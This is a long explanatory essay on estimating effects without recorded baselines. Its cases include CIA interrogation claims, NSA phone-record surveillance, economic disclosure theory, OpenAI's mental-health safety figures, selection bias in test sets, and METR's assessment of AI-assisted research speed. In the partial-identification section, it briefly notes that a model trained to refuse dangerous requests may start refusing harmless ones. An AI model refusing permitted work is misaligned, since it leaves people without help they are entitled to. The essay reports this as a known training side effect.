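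Al-Baluchi's disclosure of the courier's role passes the test of dates, but it is hard to call the information otherwise unavailable, because Ghul gave a fuller account about eight months later, before anyone used the techniques on him. Ghul's account shows that the information would have come anyway only if it didn't depend on al-Baluchi's disclosure. In its reply, the CIA explains that what its detainees revealed about al-Kuwaiti prompted it to ask others about him. If officers were interested in al-Kuwaiti only because of al-Baluchi, Ghul's answers might never have come without the techniques used on al-Baluchi.

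The records make that unlikely. In June 2002, almost a year before al-Baluchi's capture, headquarters asked for Abu Zubaydah to be questioned about al-Kuwaiti, although there is no sign that anyone questioned him about it before his isolation began five days later. Ghul brought up al-Kuwaiti in answer to questions about bin Laden's whereabouts, which the CIA would certainly have asked anyway. Al-Baluchi may have given the agency a head start of several months, which can be valuable but is far from showing that the agency needed his information.

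### How much is really unknowable

In remarks broadcast by PBS, Brennan said it was "unknown and unknowable" whether the techniques produced the information. Those words mean different things, because a fact can be unknown only because nobody ran the comparison that would have revealed it.

The committee had used a similar argument against the agency. It wrote in its April 2014 findings that CIA officers had used the techniques almost immediately on at least seven prisoners, "making it impossible to determine" whether gentler questioning would have got the same information. Chambliss and colleagues dismissed this as "an appeal to unknowable facts", and the committee later toned the sentence down. The original point was sound, but it doesn't show that ordinary questioning would have worked.

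Statistics can be more precise than either side was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity* as the chance that a result would not have occurred without the intervention, in a case where both the intervention and the result did occur. Jin Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely data can pin it down. Write x for the technique and x' for ordinary questioning, y for getting the information and y' for not getting it. P(y|x) is then the share of prisoners who give the information under the technique. If the two groups are comparable, the probability of necessity is

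at least [P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x), or zero if that is negative,

and at most P(y'|x') / P(y|x), or one if that is greater than one.

Suppose the technique gets information from 6 men in 10, and ordinary questioning gets it from 5 in 10 similar men. The lower bound is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.6, or about 17 per cent, and the upper bound is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83 per cent.

The bounds come from considering how each of 10 typical men would respond to both methods. Six would talk under the technique and five under ordinary questioning. Let a be the number who would talk either way. Then 6 − a would talk only under the technique, 5 − a only under ordinary questioning, and a − 1 under neither. None of these numbers can be negative, so a must lie between 1 and 5. Of the six men who would talk under the technique, then, as few as one or as many as five would not have talked under ordinary questioning.

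The higher figure requires the technique to do harm as well as good. When a is 1, four men who would have talked under ordinary questioning fall silent under the technique. If an intervention never has that effect, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound, here 17 per cent. That assumption is plausible for some medicines but doubtful for coercion, which could make a cooperative prisoner hostile or so frightened that he invents things.

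What remains uncertain depends heavily on how well ordinary questioning works. Keeping the technique's success rate at 6 in 10:

| Success under ordinary questioning | Probability that a successful case needed the technique |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% to 100% |
| 5 in 10 | 17% to 83% |
| 9 in 10 | 0% to 17% |
| Not measured | 0% to 100% |

Brennan's "unknowable" describes the last row, where any answer is possible because there is no figure for ordinary questioning. The other rows show what a comparison group could have contributed. In two of them, it would have nearly settled whether the result would have come anyway.

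By the minority's figures, 82 per cent of prisoners produced some intelligence with the techniques and 57.5 per cent did without them. If the two groups had been comparable, the formula would put the probability of necessity, the share of successful cases in which the techniques were needed, between about 30 and 52 per cent. Even taken at face value, the figures would not support a general claim that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable.

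Brennan is partly right. In the middle row, testing thousands more prisoners would make the success rates more accurate but would not bring 17 and 83 any closer together, because no man can go through both methods for the first time. Nobody will know for certain what al-Baluchi would have told a patient questioner in the summer of 2003. But the CIA could have learned how often men like him talked without coercion by questioning them in the ordinary way first. It did this with Ghul, so we know that he made his main disclosure about the courier without coercion.

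### The telephone records

From 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under orders from a secret court. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013, officials defended the agency's surveillance with a similar claim, that it had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots.

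The figure covered both the telephone records programme and another that collected the communications of foreigners abroad. At a Senate hearing that October, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The telephone records had contributed to 12 cases, but investigators may have reached the same result in those cases without them.

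The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined that question with access to classified material. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. He was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without them.

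In 2014 New America, a research organisation in Washington, published *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, in which Peter Bergen, David Sterman and colleagues examined what had started the investigations of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since the 9/11 attacks. The bulk telephone records appeared to have started at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four. Surveillance of foreigners abroad accounted for 4.4 per cent. Older methods, such as informants and tips from the public, had started most of the investigations.

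This count is fairer than one that starts from the agency's own list of successes, because it includes the cases in which the programme did nothing. But New America relied on public information, which might leave out a secret tip, and looked only at how investigations began. The board could see classified details and also considered later contributions, so its finding makes it less likely that New America overlooked the programme's successes.

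The programme's defenders replied that stopping plots was too narrow a measure. Some emphasised speed, since the NSA could trace a suspect's contacts across several phone companies at once instead of asking each company separately. But the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which a quicker answer changed what happened. New America noted that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before it began investigating Moalin and tapping his phone. A review group appointed by President Obama had also concluded in December 2013 that investigators could readily have got the information in time with conventional court orders.

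The other reply was that the records provided reassurance. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of two members of the five-member board who opposed its recommendation to end the programme, argued that a tool has value if it helps investigators decide which threats deserve their attention, or gives them "peace of mind". This seems right, because when a plot comes to light abroad, learning that the plotters have no contacts in the United States can save agents a lot of wasted work. The board accepted that this had some value but doubted that it justified collecting everybody's records.

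However, reassurance is a different outcome from a disrupted plot, so claims about it need their own evidence. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something that was there. In February 2014 *The Washington Post* reported officials' estimates that the NSA was collecting less than 30 per cent of Americans' call records. If a plotter had made one incriminating call, and the database held a random 30 per cent of all calls, a search would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing it.

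## Reading a report that leaves out the earlier figures

A missing figure can be evidence. Suppose a developer announces that its model scores 90 after training but doesn't give the score before. A low earlier score would make the training look good, so a developer who had one would probably publish it. The omission therefore suggests that the earlier score was high or that nobody measured it. Which is more likely depends mostly on whether the developer would be expected to have measured it.

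### Why a reader might assume the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a merchant who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the merchant has counted them. The merchant may leave a box unlabeled but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers should conclude it is empty, because a merchant with even three apples would gain by writing "at least three". A label reading "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, so the merchant does best by giving the true number.

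Economists call this process unravelling, because one group after another stops benefiting from silence. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, people will expect the rest to average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs, which lowers the expected average for those still silent to 2.45. This continues until nobody gains by staying silent.

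Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The argument requires that the buyer can tell when something is missing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. This rule is useful for reading reports about AI models, but the reader has to know how many tests the developer ran. If a developer ran 20 comparable safety tests and published the five with the largest gains, a reader should assume that none of the other 15 showed a larger gain than the smallest of the five.

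A low baseline makes the gain from training look larger. When a report omits the baseline, a fully sceptical reader would therefore assume the highest one that fits the published figures, and so the smallest gain. That is reasonable when the author clearly has the records, as the CIA did when it left intelligence from other sources out of its success stories, but it can be unfair to an author who has no records.

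### When the author may have no record

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that a manager may have no information and no way to prove that. Investors can't tell that manager from one who is hiding bad news, so they treat both alike, which benefits the one with bad news.

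Suppose 100 developers each report a score of 90 after training. Half had a baseline of 20 and half had a baseline of 60. In each half, 80 per cent have a record of their baseline. Of the developers with a record, only those whose baseline was 20 publish it.

So 40 developers publish their baseline and 60 don't. Of those 60, 10 had a baseline of 20 but no record of it, and 50 had a baseline of 60. When a report leaves out the baseline, the probability that it was 60 therefore rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The expected gain falls from 50 points, halfway between 70 and 30, to (10 × 70 + 50 × 30) / 60, or about 37.

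The developers with a record of 60 have a good reason to withhold it, because publishing it would reveal a gain of 30, while readers expect a gain of 37 when no record is published. But only 40 of the 60 developers who publish no record are withholding one, so a reader who accused them all of concealment would be wrong about a third.

The result depends on how likely it is that a record exists:

| Chance that the developer has a record | Chance that a silent developer's baseline was 60 | Expected gain |
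|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 50% | 67% | 43 points |
| 80% | 83% | 37 points |
| 95% | 95% | 32 points |
| 100% | 100% | 30 points |

Grossman's argument applies in the last row, but in the first row a reader can infer nothing from the omission. A reader can decide which row is closest by checking whether the developer usually runs the test on every release and whether the old model is still available. An automated test of a saved model takes little effort, so a developer who cares about the result has probably run it. Having doctors grade hundreds of conversations is expensive, and quite plausibly nobody did this for the old model.

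Authors have other reasons to leave out a figure. Publishing it can have drawbacks, which may outweigh the benefit if the figure is only modestly favourable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that an author may be unsure what the audience wants to hear. AI developers face this problem because a low baseline makes the training look effective but also means that the company was offering the public a worse product. Customers might be impressed by the gain while a regulator asks about the baseline. However, Smith notes that managers often publish bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

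### OpenAI's figures on conversations about mental health

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It mainly compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, released on 15 August and 3 October. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for instance by writing ideal responses and rating responses from different models.

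OpenAI did publish a baseline for the new model's responses. In a test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, automated graders judged that 27 per cent of the August version's responses fully complied with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 92 per cent of the October version's. The company also estimated the change in real conversations and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older model.

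| Area | Compliant in OpenAI's test, August and October | Fall in non-compliant responses in that test | Estimated fall in real use since August | Clinicians' estimate of the fall compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% and 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% and 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

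The third column is calculated from the second. In the first row, for example, non-compliant responses fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent.

All the figures favour the new model, but they don't measure the same gain. The clinicians' estimates are the smallest. This may be because human experts were less impressed than the automated graders, or because the baseline is different, since OpenAI published the clinicians' results only against GPT-4o. A reader would need the clinicians' ratings of the August version to separate the two effects. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

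For its estimates of real use, OpenAI gave neither the starting rate nor the final one. A fall of 65 per cent could mean going from 20 bad responses in every 100 to 7, or from 2 to 0.7, and these would matter very differently to users. The estimate for self-harm also doesn't separate the effect of the improved model from that of additional safeguards, because OpenAI attributed the fall to both together.

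### The missing months

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to put the first group at about 560,000 people and each of the others at about 1.2 million.

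OpenAI gave no such figures for earlier months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the release a "great first step" in an essay for *The New York Times* but criticised the company for publishing the rates "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that Adler also answered "Prove it" to a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had managed to mitigate the serious mental health issues.

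A single month cannot show a trend, but earlier months alone would not prove Altman's claim either. If the share of users with suicidal intent had been 0.20 per cent in July, the fall to 0.15 might reflect safer responses or many new users joining for help with homework. The rates also include people who would have been ill even without ChatGPT. A company can improve how the model handles distress without reducing the share of users who are distressed.

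OpenAI probably could have estimated the rates for August, because it estimated how much bad responses to such conversations had fallen since then. But it described the rates as an "initial analysis", so it may have had no earlier figures to publish. It is also unclear which result would have looked bad. Lower rates in earlier months would suggest a growing problem, while higher rates would suggest that even more people had been at risk before the company acted. The disclosure argument works best when everyone knows which answer the author would prefer, so here it is better to treat the missing months as a gap in the data than as evidence of a bad trend.

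Later figures may not make up for the missing earlier ones. OpenAI warned that its tools would evolve and that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". Stephanie Nguyen and two colleagues, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected to this and to the lack of a commitment to update the figures regularly. They wanted measurements over time so the public could see whether harms were declining.

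The warning is reasonable in itself, since a company shouldn't keep using a bad classifier just to keep its figures comparable. But when it changes its method, it can run the old and new methods on the same month's data. If the old one finds 0.10 per cent and the new one 0.15 per cent, readers will know that the change of method accounts for that month's 0.05-point difference, and they can allow for it when comparing later figures with earlier ones.

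In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context for recognising risks that become clear only over time. NeuronFeed reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases within long conversations, and by 39 per cent across multiple conversations. A reader needs the starting rate here too, because a 50 per cent improvement could mean going from 20 safe responses in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90. OpenAI also compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries, and found that users had no meaningful preference. This comparison doesn't require records from earlier months.

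### How the test conversations were chosen

The rise from 27 to 92 per cent is the most striking result in the announcement, but OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains this choice and says that the low initial scores reflect it. OpenAI also warned that the error rates don't represent average use. Testing hard cases is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show any improvement. But choosing cases that the old model failed can make a gain look larger than it is, or make one appear where there was none.

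A developer might give 1,000 prompts to a model that fails 20 per cent of the time, entirely at random. The model fails 200, and the developer keeps those as a test set, on which the model has by definition scored 0 per cent. The developer then runs the unchanged model on them again. It fails 20 per cent of the 200, or 40, and passes 160, so its score appears to have risen from 0 to 80 per cent.

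This is regression to the mean in an extreme form, because the developer has selected cases of pure bad luck. To remove the effect, the developer can rerun the old model on the selected prompts and use the second score as the baseline. In this example both models would then score about 80 per cent, and the gain would disappear.

OpenAI seems to have done something like this. The tests did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later. If the August version generated fresh responses for those tests, luck in choosing the cases shouldn't explain much of the difference.

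A second run doesn't help if the failures are consistent. Suppose two models each fail 20 per cent of prompts, and each model fails on its own same set of prompts every time. The second model fails 20 per cent of the prompts that the first one fails. On a test set made from the first model's failures, the first will score 0 however often the developer repeats the test, and the second will score 80. On a set made from the second model's failures, the scores would be reversed. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without regard to how either model did on them.

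The older test sets in the addendum offer a partial check, particularly those on self-harm, because the update was meant to improve that area too. The score rose from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent on self-harm intent and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent on self-harm instructions. These gains of 6 to 9 points are much smaller than the 65 points on the new mental health test, but the older scores started higher and had less room to rise. Failures still fell substantially, by 47 and 44 per cent. Like the new test, the older sets were deliberately difficult, so they are not a random sample of conversations.

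*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that a lab at M.I.T., which had earlier studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI, found the new model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises. Together with the estimates from real use, this makes it likely that the October version was better. But the jump from 27 to 92 doesn't measure how much better it was for a typical user in distress.

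### A comparison that outsiders ran

An outsider can sometimes measure the missing baseline. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained under the hashtag #keep4o that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* while programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface. They compared it with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

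The study used 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a lonely pensioner coming to depend on a chatbot. A clinical psychologist designed them to cover particular problems, rather than collecting conversations that GPT-4o had handled badly. Each scenario had 10 scripted user messages, so every model received the same messages regardless of its replies. Running each scenario five times gave 70 conversations per model and 2,100 responses in all. An automated grader scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier conversation into account.

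| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice, both by statistically significant margins. The weighted total hardly changed. A developer could claim that safety had improved by publishing only the crisis detection results, and a critic could claim that it had declined by publishing only the results on unsafe advice. Someone who published only the total would give the impression that nothing had changed.

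Averages over whole conversations also hid low scores in some exchanges. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection across the conversation, but only 3.6 in the second and third exchanges. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, never fell below 7.8. It did worse than GPT-4o in the scenario about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

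Keeman and Keeman had no human experts check the scores, and the grader was a product of the first author's company. They acknowledge both points, and also that an apologetic tone can affect automated graders' scores. If the newer models just phrase their concern in a way the grader scores higher, some of the gain in crisis detection may not be real. With only 14 scenarios, the results could also depend on which situations the psychologist chose.

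The study also doesn't test OpenAI's October update, because it didn't include either version of the default model that OpenAI compared. The three models it did include differ in far more than their safety training, so the study can show that behaviour changed from one model to another, but not which part of development caused the change.

### Records to ask for

It is worth asking a developer whether an earlier figure exists even if the developer is unlikely to release it. "We never measured it" and "we measured it but won't publish it" justify different conclusions, and a reader who gets the second answer no longer has to allow for the chance that there is no record. The reader can then ask for the following:

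- The score of the version immediately before the intervention, on the same test with the same grader and settings. If people did the grading, they should have rated both versions, and the report should include how often they disagreed.
- A list of every test the developer ran, including unpublished ones. Georgetown Law's questions for AI companies include how many safety tests they ran before a release and what proportion of their internal safety evaluations they make public.
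- The rates before and after, with the number of cases, as well as the percentage change.
- An account of how the developer chose the test cases, which model's failures it used, and whether it ran that model again after choosing them. Results on a random sample of ordinary conversations would be a useful check.
- Confirmation that the developer kept the test conversations, and close copies of them, out of the training data.
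- Results for each area, and for each stage of a long conversation, so that an average can't hide a decline.
- Monthly figures for any trend, with at least one month measured by both methods whenever the method changes.
- Dates for every other safeguard introduced in the same period.

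## Working with a baseline that was never recorded

Sometimes a developer has no earlier score because nobody measured it. The best remedy is to run the old system again. If that is impossible, a reader can estimate the baseline from surviving results, from the trend in a group that did not receive the intervention, or from what people remember. These options are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, because the later ones depend more on assumptions that nobody can check.

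### Running the old system again

A developer can give today's test to a checkpoint saved before the intervention, which isn't possible with a prisoner, because nobody can restore him to his earlier state. This assumes that the old model still behaves as it did then. That is a safe assumption for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a stored file doesn't change. It is less safe for the filters and standing instructions around the model, which the developer would also have to restore.

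Anyone with suitable computers can test the checkpoints of an open model such as OLMo 3, but the company decides who can test a closed one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of "all publicly released models" and those in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Other labs may well keep their weights without promising to, but an outsider can't count on it.

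Even Anthropic's promise may not cover the most useful baseline. To measure the effect of safety training, a tester needs the checkpoint from just before that training, and the company may never have released that checkpoint or put it to significant internal use.

Outsiders may be unable to test a retired model even if the company keeps its weights. Companies retire models because public access is costly to maintain. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the drawbacks of retiring models. According to Mowshowitz, the company is exploring ways to preserve access once doing so becomes cheaper and simpler. An outsider who wants to test a closed model should do it before the model is retired, as Keeman and Keeman did with GPT-4o. Afterwards, the outsider may have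 to ask the company for access, or send it the test questions and trust it to report the answers.

### Working from the records that survive

Suppose a model now passes 90 per cent of a test's cases. The old model is gone, but its results survive for 40 per cent of the same cases. It passed 70 per cent of those, or 28 per cent of the whole test. Its full score would be 28 per cent if it had failed all the remaining cases and 88 per cent if it had passed them all, so the gain is between 2 and 62 percentage points.

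The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of calculation. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) explains that the range is exactly as wide as the share of missing results, which is 60 points here. A larger test with the same share missing would not narrow the range.

To get a single figure, many researchers assume that data are *missing at random*, meaning that whether a result survives doesn't depend on what the result was. The old model would then have passed 70 per cent of the missing cases too, and the gain would be 20 points. But people often have reasons for keeping some results and not others. Engineers might save the failures they meant to fix, for instance, in which case the old model was better than its surviving record suggests.

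Weaker assumptions narrow the range but don't reduce it to one number. Suppose the new model passes 36 of the 40 cases that have an old result and 54 of the 60 that don't.

| Assumption about the old model | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% to 88% | 2 to 62 points |
| It failed every case that the new model fails | 28% to 82% | 8 to 62 points |
| It did no better on the missing cases than on the recorded ones | 28% to 70% | 20 to 62 points |
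| It did equally well on both | 70% | 20 points |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting results in this way, so that readers can see how much each assumption contributes and stop at the last one they believe. The assumption in the second row fails if training ever makes a model worse at something. This does happen. For example, a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones.

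Manski calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion.

Several incomplete records can be more informative together than separately. In an example of Manski's, three doctors' records put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 per cent, 20 to 60 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in every range, so it is between 50 and 60 per cent. The lower limit comes from the third doctor's range, which is the widest, and leaving out the first doctor's, which is the narrowest, would not change the result.

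The main complaint about such bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that they often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran tried the idea on surveys with missing answers but abandoned it as too conservative. The CIA's prisoners show how wide the bounds can be. By the minority senators' percentages, 32 of the 39 men subjected to the techniques produced some intelligence, as did 46 of the other 80. If the agency had used the techniques on all 119, between 32 and 112 would have produced some. If it had used them on no one, between 46 and 85 would have. Using the techniques on everyone rather than no one could therefore have resulted in anywhere from 53 fewer men producing intelligence to 66 more.

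That range covers 119 men, the entire group. With a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always as wide as the group and always includes zero when each case has a result only with the intervention or only without it, because half of the results are missing. The model test avoids this because the new model took the whole test and the old one's results survive for part of it.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) raises a different objection, that researchers who report only the bounds can overlook firmer evidence about part of the group. In the model test, passes on the 40 recorded cases rose from 28 to 36, a gain of 20 percentage points that requires no assumption about the missing results. This gain is worth reporting alongside the wider range for the whole test.

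### Borrowing a trend from an untreated group

Sometimes the developer has an old score but no way of knowing how far it would have risen anyway. Suppose a company gives one of its two chatbots a course of safety training, and that chatbot's score rises from 60 to 80. Over the same months the other chatbot, which did not get the training, rises from 55 to 68. *Difference-in-differences* uses the second rise as an estimate of what would have happened to the first chatbot without the training:

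(80 − 60) − (68 − 55) = 20 − 13 = 7 points

Unlike a simple comparison of final scores, this method can work even if the two chatbots start from different scores. It assumes that both would have improved by the same amount without the training (*parallel trends*). Manski calls this assumption "questionable". He adds that even where it holds, the method only reveals the effect on cases whose treatment changed, so the 7 points might not apply to the company's other chatbots.

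The assumption can depend on the choice of scale. The untreated chatbot's failures fell from 45 per cent to 32, a reduction of 29 per cent. If the treated chatbot's failures would have fallen by the same proportion without the training, they would have gone from 40 per cent to about 28. Its score would then have reached about 72, and the training's effect would be about 8 points instead of 7. The two estimates are close here, but they can differ a lot when the groups start far apart.

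Scores from several earlier versions would help, because if the two chatbots had improved together for a year before the training, it would be easier to believe that they would have continued to do so without it. If the company chose the first chatbot because it had just had an unusually bad month, some of its recovery would be regression to the mean. And if engineers copied part of the training into the other chatbot, subtracting that chatbot's change in score would also subtract part of the training's effect.

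Ordinary business records can supply both the earlier figures and the untreated group. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University used such records to study companies that introduced AI agents for programming. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data covered more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After introducing the agents, the companies produced 30 per cent more lines of code, but the rate at which they finished tasks and major features showed no statistically significant change. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, one likely reason is that the average review of new code lengthened from about 7 days to more than 10.

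These records became a baseline without anyone needing to predict it in 2021. But by March 2026, 95 per cent of the companies had introduced the agents. Anyone studying a newer generation of tools will therefore find few companies without agents for comparison, and those few are probably unusual.

### When the score was already rising

An *interrupted time series* needs no untreated group. The analyst fits a trend to repeated measurements from before the intervention, extends it past the starting date, and compares it with the measurements taken afterward.

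Without this step, an existing upward trend is easy to mistake for an effect. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 points every month, from 60 in January to 82 in December, because of routine improvements. The developer introduces a new kind of training at the start of July. The average score is 65 for the first half of the year and 77 for the second, so simply comparing the two averages would suggest that the training added 12 points. But the old trend predicts every later score, and the training had no effect. If the score had instead jumped to 77 in July, when the trend predicted 72, and then kept rising by 2 points a month, the estimated effect would be 5 points.

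The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, a score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so extending a rising trend that is already close to that limit could make a useful intervention look harmful.

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a comparison of this sort inside Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster now that its researchers had AI to help them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

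METR had trends from before and after the change, so it did not mistake ordinary progress for an effect. The size of the change is still uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration would be a return to the normal pace.

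It can also be hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at a model called Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. A reader with only the public series might reasonably have concluded that there was just one jump.

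Even a definite acceleration would not show that AI assistance caused it. Researchers adopted better tools gradually, so the assistance had no single starting date. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

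### Asking people to remember

When there is no old system, no records and no untreated group, the usual last resort is to ask the people involved how much difference the intervention made. To answer, they have to remember how things were before and imagine how things would have gone without it. METR compared such answers with a measured result in a trial of AI programming tools.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. Each programmer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers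 mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' recollection afterwards | 20% less |
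| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers finished the study believing that AI had saved them time, when it had slowed them down. Suppose one of them took 119 minutes to do a task with AI and thought AI had cut the time by 20 per cent. That programmer would conclude that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. By the trial's estimate, it would have taken 100. The remembered baseline is about 50 per cent too long, which makes a 19-minute loss look like a 30-minute saving.

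The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the difference AI made. One possible reason is that some of them found the work less tiring with AI. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking what it produced.

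The trial is open to sensible objections. It had only sixteen participants, and the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The programmers knew when they were allowed to use AI, and several said the study had led them to overuse it. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to offer them than it might a newcomer. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to programmers in general.

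The programmers also timed themselves. But they believed AI was making them faster, so any bias from that belief would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

Platformer objected that studies like this lag far behind the tools. That is a good reason not to quote the 19 per cent as a fact about AI today, but it doesn't make the recollections more reliable, because the programmers misjudged tools they had just used.

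### The follow-up, and the people who would not take part

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the result.

AI appeared to have begun helping, though the confidence intervals for both groups include no effect. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time when they could use it (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

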